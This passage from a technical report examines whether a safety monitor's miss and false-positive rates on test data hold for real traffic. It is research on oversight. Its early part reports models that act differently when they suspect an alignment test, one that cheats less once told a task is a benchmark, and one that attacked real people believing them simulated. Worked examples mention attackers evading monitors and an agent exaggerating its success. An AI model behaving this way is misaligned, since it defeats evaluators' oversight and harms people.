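| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |

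Conventional tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. The copy's mistakes on real traffic mostly involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Replayed conversations therefore greatly weaken the arrow from S to conduct. Some differences remain, because a model can mistake a test for real use and still face a situation unlike the one it will meet in deployment. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this "eval-deployment mismatch".

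Newer models may suspect more often that they are being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an AISI figure that a recent model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of cases in one pre-release test. A model may consider this without acting on it, and the evidence about what models do next is mixed.

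In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and similar obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable production situations. A developer relying on the tests would therefore have overestimated misconduct in production. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved the results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

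*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the behavior of the open model Qwen3-32B also depended on what it thought was being tested. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of its limits. A single arrow from S to conduct therefore represents at least two effects, which can act in opposite directions.

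The effect can change from one version of a model to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that peralice calls very tentative. With an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. A correction a developer worked out on Fable 5.1 would have been almost useless for Fable 5.2.

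Developers seldom publish such corrections. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. Cheema adds that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness improved or worsened the model's conduct.

Models also sometimes mistake real situations for tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which a model attacked real people. In replications, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. Some of the behaviour a monitor screens in deployment may therefore come from a model that believes it is being tested.

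## How can the assumptions behind the transfer be tested?

Anyone who applies an error rate to a new population, or recalculates it there, assumes that the two populations have something in common. Unlabelled inputs from the new population can refute some of these assumptions, but only labelled inputs, which the operator usually lacks, can refute others.

| Assumption | Evidence that could refute it | Labels needed from the target? |
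|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs is the same | A classifier that can tell the two sets of inputs apart | No |
| Overlap | Target inputs of a kind that the source never produces | No |
| Label shift | An impossible flag rate, or base rates that disagree between thresholds | No, but many violations leave no trace |
| An identical input is equally likely to be harmful in both populations | Labelled target inputs | Yes |
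| The monitor errs equally often within each kind of input | Labelled target inputs, or indirectly, disagreement among several labelled sources | Only for a direct test |

### Telling the two populations apart

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Many classical tests work well only for single numbers, which makes them a poor fit for text. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use an ordinary classifier instead:

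1. Take equal numbers of inputs from the source and the target, and mark each with its origin.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the origin.
4. Measure its accuracy on the inputs set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

If the populations are the same, the classifier's accuracy on n held-out inputs varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ (2√n). For 1,000 inputs that is 1.6 percentage points, so chance would produce an accuracy above 52.6% only 5% of the time. If the populations differ and the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, a test with this 5% false-positive rate detects the difference about 94% of the time with 1,000 held-out inputs, but only 26% of the time with 100.

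The test also helps to show where the populations differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried it on papers from a machine-learning conference. With between 138 and 394 held-out papers, it distinguished every pair of topics they compared in all 500 trials. The classifier's weights showed that it had used word stems such as "markov" and "infer" to identify papers on Bayesian inference, and "inequ" and "norm" to identify papers on learning theory. An operator could examine the classifier's weights in the same way and read the inputs it classifies most confidently.

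*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains that the classifier's confidence, expressed as odds, estimates how much more common an input is in one population than in the other, up to a known constant. Reweighting uses these same odds as weights. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of inputs from each population and gives an input a 99% chance of coming from the target, such inputs are about 99 times as common in the target as in the other population.

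This gives a practical check of overlap. If inputs that are about 100 times more common in the target than in the source make up 10% of the target, they make up only about 0.1% of the source, so a test set of 1,000 would contain about one. Overlap holds in principle, but one example is too few to estimate a miss rate. A kind of input may also exist in the source but be missing from the test set. If 1,000 test inputs include none of some kind, that kind could still make up as much as 0.3% of the source.

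### A detected difference may not matter

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also applied the test to generated pictures of faces and bedrooms. The test separated them from real photographs almost perfectly, however good the pictures looked, because the generators had left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. The researchers then passed all the images through a network trained on natural photographs and ran the test on that network's features instead of the pixels. After this change, the test could rank the generators.

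Generated text can contain trivial marks of its origin. Fomin's classifier could usually identify which dataset a prompt came from, but a monitor whose output doesn't depend on such marks will make the same errors with or without them. So if a classifier can tell two sets of inputs apart, the inputs differ, but the monitor's error rates on them may still be the same.

An operator can learn more about the error rates by comparing the monitor's scores than by comparing the texts. If harmful inputs are rare, the scores on live traffic should closely match those on the harmless half of the test set. A mismatch suggests that the false-positive rate has changed. The comparison gives almost no information about misses, because harmful inputs make up too little of the traffic to affect the overall scores.

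For the same reason, a negative result is weak evidence that the miss rate has held. Suppose two chat services each receive one harmful input in 10,000. On the second service, attackers use only a new phrasing that never occurs on the first, and the monitor always misses it, so the miss rate is 100%. But the two populations differ in only 0.01% of their inputs, so even the best possible classifier would correctly tell which service an input came from just 50.005% of the time. The accuracy test would need more than 600 million held-out inputs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

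*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* bases its test on the classifier's probabilities instead of its accuracy. That could require far fewer inputs here, since even one text that could never occur on the first service would show that the two populations differ. But the classifier would first have to learn the new phrasing from a few examples among many thousands of ordinary requests.

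### The same data with different error rates

Unlabelled inputs can't show whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed, however many an operator collects. For example, suppose texts are either alarming or ordinary, and a monitor flags exactly the alarming ones. The validation set has 1,000 harmful texts, of which 900 are alarming, and 1,000 harmless texts, of which 100 are alarming, so both error rates are 10%. The operator also has 10,000 unlabelled texts from the target, of which 2,000 are alarming.

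Under covariate shift, 90% of alarming texts and 10% of ordinary texts are harmful in the target population, as in validation. Under label shift, both error rates are still 10%, and a base rate of 12.5% explains the 2,000 flags.

| What is true of the target | Harmful among 2,000 flagged | Harmful among 8,000 unflagged | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 1,800 | 800 | 31% | 2.7% |
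| Label shift | 1,125 | 125 | 10% | 10% |
| Attackers make their requests look ordinary | 200 | 600 | 75% | 20% |

The operator would see the same data in all three cases. With more unlabelled texts, the operator could measure the 20% flag rate more precisely, but still couldn't tell which case is true.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knows the full source distribution and the distribution of unlabelled target inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if their assumptions also determine the probability of each label given the input there. Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for the target. No single method can be right under both covariate shift and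 label shift. The theorem concerns methods that must work for any classifier, so a developer who knows something specific about how a monitor errs might still do better.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) had already proved related limits on learning a classifier for a new population. In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source population contains every second point, all labelled 0, and the target population contains the points in between, all labelled 1. No point has different labels in the two populations, so covariate shift holds. If the points are close together, any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of each population, so a test that compares such stretches finds hardly any difference.

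A learner that can only choose a cut-off on the line will find one that makes no errors on the source but is wrong on nearly every target input. The source and target in this example share no points, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving each population a tiny share of the other's points would not change the outcome. They also show that reweighting can greatly improve learning in one task and badly damage it in another, even though the learner's data look the same in both. These results are about training a new classifier. An operator usually wants to know the error rates of an existing monitor, and similar-looking inputs don't guarantee that those rates will hold either.

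### Predicting accuracy without labels

Several methods predict a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled inputs. Each assumes a particular relationship between the classifier's confidence or consistency and its errors on the target population. Garg and colleagues propose one called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). If a classifier is right on 90% of validation inputs, ATC finds the confidence level that 90% of those inputs exceed. If only 80% of target inputs exceed the same level, ATC predicts an accuracy of 80%.

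The table compares ATC with two alternatives. The errors are average gaps between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points. The last column covers four image datasets in which the target contained new varieties of familiar categories.

| Method | What must hold in the target | Error on online comments | Error on new varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the classifier's confidence | Confidence matches accuracy | 11 | 22–30 |
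| Train two copies and count their disagreements | Copies disagree as often as one of them errs | 17 | 21–30 |
| ATC | The source's confidence threshold still gives the right share | 7 | 7–18 |

ATC did much better than the others, and its predictions were often within a few points of the true accuracy on milder changes, such as a new version of the same image collection. Every method did worse on new varieties of input, which an operator should expect when real users replace a generator. Garg and colleagues also point out that ATC can overestimate accuracy if the target inputs lie closer to the boundary between the classes than the source inputs did.

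A more basic problem for monitors is that these methods predict overall accuracy. If 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate and misses every harmful input. An operator would therefore learn very little about the miss rate even from a perfect estimate of accuracy. None of the three methods can detect confident mistakes either. If a monitor labels a veiled request for a poison recipe harmless with high confidence, a second copy trained on the same data will probably agree with it.

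### Do several sources agree?

A developer with labelled inputs from several generators or datasets can test the transfer assumption among them, using a method from medicine. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues, 2020) combines randomised trials to estimate a treatment's effect in a new group of patients. It assumes that patients with the same measured characteristics benefit equally in every trial and in the new group. If so, the trials must agree with one another for similar patients, and researchers can check this from the trial data alone.

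For a monitor with m labelled sources, the corresponding prediction about misses is:

P₁(M ≤ τ | Y = 1, z) = P₂(M ≤ τ | Y = 1, z) = … = Pₘ(M ≤ τ | Y = 1, z)

Harmful inputs of the same kind z should have the same miss rate in every source. Suppose z is length, three generators each write 200 long harmful requests, and the monitor misses 30, 36 and 60 of them. If the true miss rates were equal, differences this large would occur less than once in 1,000 times. So length alone doesn't explain how the monitor's errors vary between these generators, and we have little reason to expect it to for real users.

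The test has to compare miss rates within each kind of input, because two generators that write different mixes of short and long requests can produce different overall miss rates even when the assumption holds. Dahabreh and colleagues make the same criticism of the usual test for differences between medical trials, which compares average effects in groups with different mixes of patients. They recommend adjusting every trial to the target population's mix of patients before comparing the results.

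The main weakness of the test is low power. If the true miss rates for long requests are 15% and 30% on two generators, the test would detect the difference about 95% of the time with 200 harmful examples from each, but only about 20% of the time with 20 from each. Dividing the inputs by language, length and topic soon leaves groups that small. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) note in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* that tests of this type lose power as researchers adjust for more variables. When the developer adds features, the assumption therefore becomes more plausible but also harder to refute.

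Dahabreh and colleagues illustrate the method with a trial of a hepatitis C drug at ten research centres. They treated the largest centre, with 202 patients, as the target and the other nine as separate trials. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, they predicted from the nine centres together that the drug would lower platelet counts at the target centre by 43.7 or 42.4 units, depending on the method of adjustment. The target centre's own data gave 45.7. Predictions from individual centres varied much more, and some centres were so small that the researchers had to leave several characteristics out of the adjustment. With so few patients, they could not tell whether a centre's estimate differed because of chance, a poor statistical model or a real difference.

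Very large samples have the opposite problem, since even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Dahabreh and colleagues let experts decide whether estimates are close enough. An operator could decide before the test how large a difference would matter, such as five percentage points in the miss rate.

Even a powerful test checks only whether the sources agree. Agreement among generators is weak evidence about people, because generators share many traits that people don't. They learned from similar text, have often had similar safety training, and usually follow instructions written by the same developer. Checkervarty's experiments are consistent with this concern. The choice of generator mattered little, and probes transferred better between kinds of generated text than between kinds of real text.

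Suppose the generators would agree 90% of the time if the monitor's error rates carried over to real users, and 80% of the time if they didn't. A developer who was 50% confident that the rates carry over should then be only 53% confident after seeing the generators agree. The populations may have been too alike to provide a hard test, as can happen when a prediction model's calibration and discrimination both hold in a second clinic. Agreement between generated requests, requests from paid testers and public conversations would be much better evidence, because those sources differ in ways that could change the error rates.

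### When a prediction fails

Labels from part of the target allow a more direct check. *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* (Hussain, Shih and colleagues, 2022) opens with an example from cancer treatment. A randomised trial had measured a drug's effect in patients whose myeloma had returned, but doctors also wanted to know its effect in newly diagnosed patients. Records of ordinary treatment covered both groups, but different analyses of those records reached conflicting conclusions. Hussain and colleagues compare each analysis with the trial on the patients both cover and discard any that disagrees with the trial by more than chance allows. They then report a range wide enough to include the confidence intervals of the rest.

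An operator could do the same with methods for estimating a miss rate. Suppose the operator has labelled 300 harmful English requests, of which the monitor misses 30%, but has no labelled Polish requests.

| Method of estimation | Prediction for English | Prediction for Polish, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the developer's rate over unchanged | 15% | 15% (13–17%) |
| Reweight by length | 27% | 35% (30–40%) |
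| Reweight by length and topic | 32% | 48% (40–56%) |

The measured rate for English has a margin of about five points either way, so the operator discards the first method and reports a range of 30% to 56% for Polish. The range is wide because the remaining methods disagree, and the English data don't show which one is right.

Hussain and colleagues guarantee that such a range will usually contain the true value in large samples if at least one of the original methods is valid for both groups. An invalid method may still pass the test, either because the sample was too small to reveal its error or because the method works for English but not for Polish. The procedure can also discard a good method. If something unrecorded distinguishes the labelled English requests from the rest of the traffic, a method could fail on them and still be right about Polish.

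A failed prediction shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. Suppose reweighting by length predicts a miss rate of 27% and the operator measures 45%. Real users may phrase their requests differently from test requests of the same length, or the test set may have contained too few long requests. The operator's reviewers may also have used a stricter definition of harm than the developer, or the developer may have updated the monitored model since the test. Karlsson and Krijthe say that a rejection by their own test, which looks for hidden common causes in non-randomised data from several sources, doesn't show which condition is false either.

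The operator can narrow down the cause by removing one difference at a time. For example, the operator can have the same reviewers relabel a sample from each population, and can run the current monitor on the developer's original test set. If the monitor now misses more of the test set inputs too, a change in the model or monitor is part of the cause.

### How wrong could the assumption be?

When an assumption can't be tested, researchers can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much the answer depends on it. Karlsson and Krijthe point out that sensitivity analysis is always possible, whereas an assumption can be tested only if it has consequences that the available data could contradict.

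Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, apply it to the condition that an identical case has the same chance of each outcome in both populations. They multiply the odds of the outcome by a factor k for every case. If p(x) is the estimated probability that an input is harmful, its new value is:

p\*(x) = k × p(x) ÷ [k × p(x) + 1 − p(x)]

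When k is 1, the condition holds exactly. The earlier correction for a known base rate solved for k, but an operator who doesn't know the base rate has to try a range of values for k.

Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million inputs. The estimated chance of harm is 50% for each flagged input and 0.1% for each of the others.

| Factor k | Harmful and flagged | Harmful and not flagged | Base rate | Miss rate |
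|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 1,667 | 198 | 0.19% | 11% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 990 | 0.60% | 17% |
| 2 | 6,667 | 1,978 | 0.86% | 23% |
| 5 | 8,333 | 4,930 | 1.33% | 37% |
| 20 | 9,524 | 19,431 | 2.90% | 67% |

The miss rate rises with k because the number of harmful inputs can at most double among the flagged inputs, from 5,000 to 10,000, but can grow by a larger factor among the unflagged ones. Harm is so rare among the unflagged inputs that multiplying its odds by five multiplies the number of harmful inputs by almost five.

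The result also depends on how the probabilities vary within each group. If half of the flagged inputs have a 99% chance of being harmful and the other half have a 1% chance, precision is still 50%, but a fivefold increase in the odds gives a miss rate of 49% instead of 37%. An operator should therefore apply the factor to each input's probability rather than the group average.

The hardest step is choosing the range for k. Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest working backwards from plausible base rates. Their example is a model that predicts death within ten years among heart patients who had surgery. In the source, which consists of patients who had declined to join a randomised trial, 18.6% died. They considered death rates in the target from half to twice that figure, which correspond to values of k from about 0.4 to 3.5. Across this range, the model's average squared error went from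 0.11 to 0.27. For the monitor in the table, halving the base rate of 0.60% corresponds to a k of about 0.36 and a miss rate of 12%, while doubling it corresponds to a k of about 4 and a miss rate of 33%.

The range of half to double is only a convenient choice, and operators are often much less certain than that about their base rate. If the developer estimated p(x) on a test set with 50% harmful inputs and only one in 10,000 of the service's inputs is harmful, the range also has to be centred far below 1. Labelled datasets from several real services would be a better guide, because the operator could see how much the odds of harm for similar inputs vary between services. Benchmarks are less useful for this because their designers choose the proportion of harmful inputs.

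The operator can also work backwards from the highest miss rate the service can tolerate. If that rate is 25%, the monitor in the example becomes unacceptable once k exceeds about 2.4. Judging whether the odds of harm could plausibly be 2.4 times as high as estimated is often easier than naming a complete range for k.

Applying a single factor to all inputs can understate the miss rate, because attackers who learn to avoid the monitor raise the odds of harm mainly among the inputs it doesn't flag. In the example, a fivefold increase in the odds among only unflagged inputs gives a miss rate of 50%, compared with 37% when the odds rise fivefold for all inputs. Dahabreh and colleagues allow their corrections to vary with patients' characteristics, and an operator could likewise use one factor for flagged inputs and another for the rest. Reviewers can check the factor for flagged inputs by reading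 them, because a fivefold increase in the odds would raise precision from 50% to 83%. But even if precision is still 50%, the miss rate could be 17% or 50%, depending on whether 990 or 4,930 of the 990,000 unflagged inputs are harmful.

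## What does it take to measure the errors directly and keep the measurement current?

A sensitivity analysis can leave an operator unsure whether a monitor misses 17% or 50% of harmful inputs, because the answer depends on inputs that nobody has read. Labelling a random sample of real traffic removes most of the assumptions behind that uncertainty, including those about how generated text differs from natural text and whether the label caused the text. The operator still has to assume that reviewers apply the policy correctly and that next month's traffic will resemble the sample.

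### The cost of a random audit

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 100 harmful inputs requires reading about a million random ones, which would take one person about nine years of full-time work at a minute each. Even then, a measured miss rate of 15% would have a margin of about seven percentage points either way. YouTube has the same difficulty measuring how common violations of its rules are. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, says that an estimate accurate to within 20% takes roughly 100 violating videos, and that random samples usually contained no violations of the rarer policies.

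A monitor can miss most harmful inputs even when reviewers find none in a large random sample of the inputs it didn't flag. Suppose that in a million inputs, the monitor correctly flags 100 harmful ones. Reviewers then read 3,000 random unflagged inputs and find none harmful. If a share p of the unflagged inputs is harmful, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 0.1%, or roughly 1,000 misses. With that bound, the miss rate (the share of harmful inputs that the monitor fails to flag) could be anywhere from zero to 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or about 90%.

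After n cases without an event, the upper bound on the event's rate is 3 ÷ n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic in reverse to show that 100,000 conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one case of misconduct if its true rate is about 0.003%.

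| Unflagged inputs read, none harmful | Upper bound on misses per million | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 120,000 | 25 | 20% |

Even with a good monitor, reviewers would often not get the result in the last row. If the monitor's true miss rate is 15%, about 18 harmful inputs remain among the million, and a random sample of 120,000 would include at least one of them 88% of the time. The reviewers would then have to read more inputs to show that the miss rate is below 20%.

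### Labelling only what the monitor flags

Reviewers usually read flagged inputs, but their labels give only the monitor's precision, not its miss rate. Adding a few labelled inputs that the monitor passed still gives a biased miss rate if the operator simply pools all the labels. Begg and Greenes described this error in medicine in 1983 as verification bias.

In *Verification Bias*, Alonzo (2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. A test detects 80 of the ill people and wrongly flags 90 healthy ones. Doctors check everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, so they find 2 of the 20 missed cases. Among the people they checked, sensitivity appears to be 98% (80 of 82) instead of the true 80%, and specificity appears to be 47% instead of the true 90%. Precision is correct at 47%, because whether doctors checked someone depended only on the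 test result.

Begg and Greenes correct the error by scaling each group back up to its full size. For a monitor, the calculation is:

estimated misses = unflagged inputs × share harmful among the labelled unflagged inputs

estimated catches = flagged inputs × share harmful among the labelled flagged inputs

miss rate = estimated misses ÷ (estimated misses + estimated catches)

In Alonzo's example, 830 people tested negative. Doctors checked 83 of them and found 2 who were ill, which scales to 20 misses among all 830. Since the test caught 80 ill people, this gives the correct miss rate of 20%. The correction can be large in real data. In a heart test study that Alonzo describes, doctors checked 62.5% of patients who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. The correction lowered the test's estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24%.

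The correction assumes that, among cases with the same test result, the ill are no more likely to be checked than the healthy. Doctors may have checked the heart patients with the most worrying symptoms, in which case the 24% estimate is too low. Without the assumption, the data are compatible with any sensitivity from 10% to 83%. An operator who mainly reads unflagged conversations that somebody reported has the same problem and will probably overestimate the miss rate. Choosing the unflagged conversations at random avoids this problem.

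But random selection doesn't make the estimate stable. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 patients, in which doctors check 40 of the 400 with normal scans.

| Ill patients among the 40 | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

One patient can change the corrected sensitivity by ten points or more. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because its doctors had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. Similarly, if an audit of a monitor finds no misses, the corrected miss rate would be 0%, so the operator should also report the upper bound.

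### Sampling by score

Reviewers will find more misses if they read more of the inputs that are likely to be harmful. The operator gives each input a known probability of selection, which rises with a classifier's score, and weights each harmful input that reviewers find by the inverse of that probability. If reviewers read a twentieth of a group, each harmful input they find there counts as 20. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if the score is poor, as long as every input has some chance of selection.

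Liu shows that the most precise estimate of how common violations are comes from sampling in proportion to the square root of each item's chance of being a violation. An input with a 1% chance of being harmful should therefore be ten times as likely to enter the sample as one with a 0.01% chance. Suppose a monitor catches 100 harmful inputs in a million and misses 50, most of them with scores just below the threshold. With 3,000 labels, the square-root rule gives roughly this plan:

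| Unflagged inputs | Number | Harmful | Labels | Harmful inputs reviewers can expect to find | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 40 | 500 | 2 | 20 |
| Low scores | 990,000 | 10 | 2,500 | 0.025 | 396 |

Reviewers following this plan have an 87% chance of finding at least one miss, compared with 14% if they label 3,000 inputs at random. If they find two misses in the first group and none in the second, they estimate 40 misses in total and a miss rate of 29%, close to the true 33%. But the second group could still contain as many as about 1,200 misses, even if reviewers find none among the 2,500 low-scoring inputs they label. If they also found one miss in that group, the estimated miss rate would rise to 81%.

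Score-based sampling helps when the monitor gave fairly high scores to most of the harmful inputs it missed, but it does little to find those to which the monitor gave very low scores. Sampling by a second model's scores may help find those if the second model makes different mistakes.

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy, compared with sampling by number of views alone. Pinterest measures how often users see violating content rather than a monitor's miss rate, but an operator could estimate both from one sample by checking which harmful items the monitor flagged. In the paper's simulations, a worse score did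 not bias the estimate but widened its confidence interval by up to 63%. Relying too heavily on the score also widened the interval. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score itself.

Some methods save labels by ignoring low-scoring items. In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) estimate the F-score of image classifiers for rare categories with up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. For the rarest categories, they sample only from the highest-scoring images, in a range that widens as labelling proceeds. They acknowledge that this can under-sample false negatives, but accept a slight bias for a much more stable estimate. That is reasonable when nearly all the positives have high scores, which an operator auditing for misses can't assume. Liu instead recommends drawing between 10%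 and 50% of the sample at random, which guarantees some labels in every region and limits how much any single item can affect the estimate.

### Mistakes by the labellers

When harm is rare, even a very careful labeller can make enough false positives that an audit of unflagged inputs greatly overestimates the miss rate. In the example with 50 misses per million, a labeller who wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless inputs as harmful would add about 1,000 false misses per million, and the measured miss rate would be above 90%.

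This mistake takes fairly little work to correct, because an audit of 3,000 inputs produces only about three false misses and experts can recheck every input marked harmful. When Pinterest's figures jump, its experts recheck the marked items that most affect the estimate.

Harmful inputs that labellers overlook are harder to recover. People tend to miss more positives when positives are rare, which is called the "prevalence effect". In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and Caplin (2026) studied this effect on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed blasts, a type of immature blood cell. They varied the share of blasts among the images on which labellers received feedback, and whether labellers gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities. Epping and Caplin conclude that operators can reduce the bias by adjusting the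 mix of feedback cases, asking for probabilities and recalibrating the answers. Harmful inputs in unflagged traffic are thousands of times rarer than the blasts in this experiment, so operators should mix known harmful examples into the review queue to measure how many the reviewers overlook.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few trusted ones

A language model can label far more inputs than people can, but it makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine N machine labels with a small random sample of n inputs that have both a machine label f and a trusted label Y:

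estimate = average of f over the N inputs − average of (f − Y) over the n inputs

The second average measures the machine's bias, and subtracting it removes that bias however poor the machine labels are. The approximate 95% interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) ÷ n + variance of f ÷ N)

Suppose an AI agent exaggerates its success in about 2% of sessions. A language model flags 2.3% of 100,000 sessions for exaggeration. Experts also read 2,000 sessions and flag 40, while the model flagged 46 of the same 2,000. The model overcounted by 0.3 percentage points in that sample, and subtracting this from 2.3% gives an estimate of 2.0%. If the model and the experts disagreed on only 10 of the 2,000 sessions, the margin of error is about 0.3 points, compared with 0.6 for the expert labels alone. Without the model, experts would have to read about 7,200 sessions to get the same precision.

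The method is much less useful for rare harms. When harm is rare, the variance of the trusted labels is roughly the share of inputs that are harmful, and the variance of f − Y is roughly the share that the machine labels wrongly. So the machine labels help only if the machine's false alarms and misses combined are rarer than the harm itself. If 50 per million unflagged inputs are harmful and the machine wrongly marks 1,000 per million as harmful, the interval is about 4.5 times as wide as with trusted labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this loss by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the machine labels. But if the machine catches 40 of the 50 harmful inputs, the adjusted method's variance is only about 3% lower than with trusted labels alone.

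The formula can understate the uncertainty when the machine is very accurate. If the machine makes 20 mistakes per million, a trusted sample of 3,000 will contain none of them about 94% of the time. The measured variance of f − Y is then zero, which makes the machine's count look almost exact. By the rule of three, however, the machine could still be wrong on up to 0.1% of inputs, which is again 1,000 per million. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give intervals that are valid in small samples, but a sample with no mistakes provides little information about the rate of rare mistakes, whatever formula is used.

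For rare harms, machine labels are more useful for choosing what experts read. In the example, the machine marks 1,040 unflagged inputs per million, and experts who read all of them find 40 of the 50 misses. Reviewers would have to read about 800,000 unflagged inputs at random to find as many. Finding 40 misses shows that the miss rate is at least 29%, but ruling out a much higher rate still takes a large random sample of the unflagged inputs the machine didn't mark. This method also requires running the machine on all the traffic, which is now practical for some services. Pinterest's system, for example, labels more than a million items a day.

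### Watching for change

An audit measures errors during the period its sample came from. An operator who reads 3,000 unflagged inputs a month and finds nothing harmful for a year has 36,000 clean labels, enough to reduce the upper bound from 1,000 misses per million to about 83. But that bound applies to the average over the year. If a new kind of misuse appeared in the last month, the first eleven samples could not have contained it.

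*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction to decide when a model's error rate has risen too far. At every step, the method takes a few labelled inputs and a larger number of machine-labelled ones, and updates a lower bound on the average error since deployment. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a chosen tolerance. The bounds are valid at all steps at once, so the operator can check constantly and still limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. That limit was 25% in most of the experiments. The guarantee doesn't require the machine labels to be accurate.

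In a question-answering test with a small language model, each step supplied 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled answers. The researchers introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, modestly earlier than step 530, when the alarm came using labelled answers alone. Better machine labels increased the gain. When GPT-4.1 did the labelling and the method adjusted how much it relied on the machine labels, the alarm came at about step 450.

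For a safety monitor, the overall error rate consists almost entirely of false positives. If one input is labelled per step and 1 in 10,000 inputs is harmful, a harmful input would be labelled about once every 10,000 steps, so the method could detect a rise in false positives long before a rise in misses. Averaging errors over the whole period since deployment also slows detection. If the miss rate is 10% for 900 days and then jumps to 50%, the average after another 100 days is only 14%, assuming the same number of harmful inputs each day.

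Other detectors need no new labels. The one in Leong (2026), *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, repeats an unlabelled two-sample test as inputs arrive. It compares a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. Leong tested it in 800 runs with four classifiers and five kinds of change, and counted a run as a success if the detector raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without a change. It succeeded in 86.8% of runs, with an average delay of about 40 inputs when it used the last 100 scores. The detector eventually raised an alarm in every run, so the failures were all false alarms.

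However, the changes were drastic, with each stream switching from 500 harmless prompts to 300 that were mostly harmful. Leong cautions that the test measures how well the detector identifies changed scores, not lost accuracy. If harmful requests become more common and the classifier scores them all correctly, the detector should raise an alarm even though the classifier is working. The detector can't identify a change if the classifier gives harmful requests the same low scores as ordinary ones. Leong tested this with 22 harmful prompts, nearly all altered so that one classifier would pass them. The detector monitoring that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

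Smaller changes were also hard to detect. The detector caught a change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of the traffic had changed. In simulations, a method that adds up small deviations over time could detect a change in 4% of the traffic after about 930 inputs, but harmful requests may be only 0.01% of traffic. The false-alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, so an operator should set the alarm threshold using traffic as varied as the service's own.

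### What conformal methods guarantee

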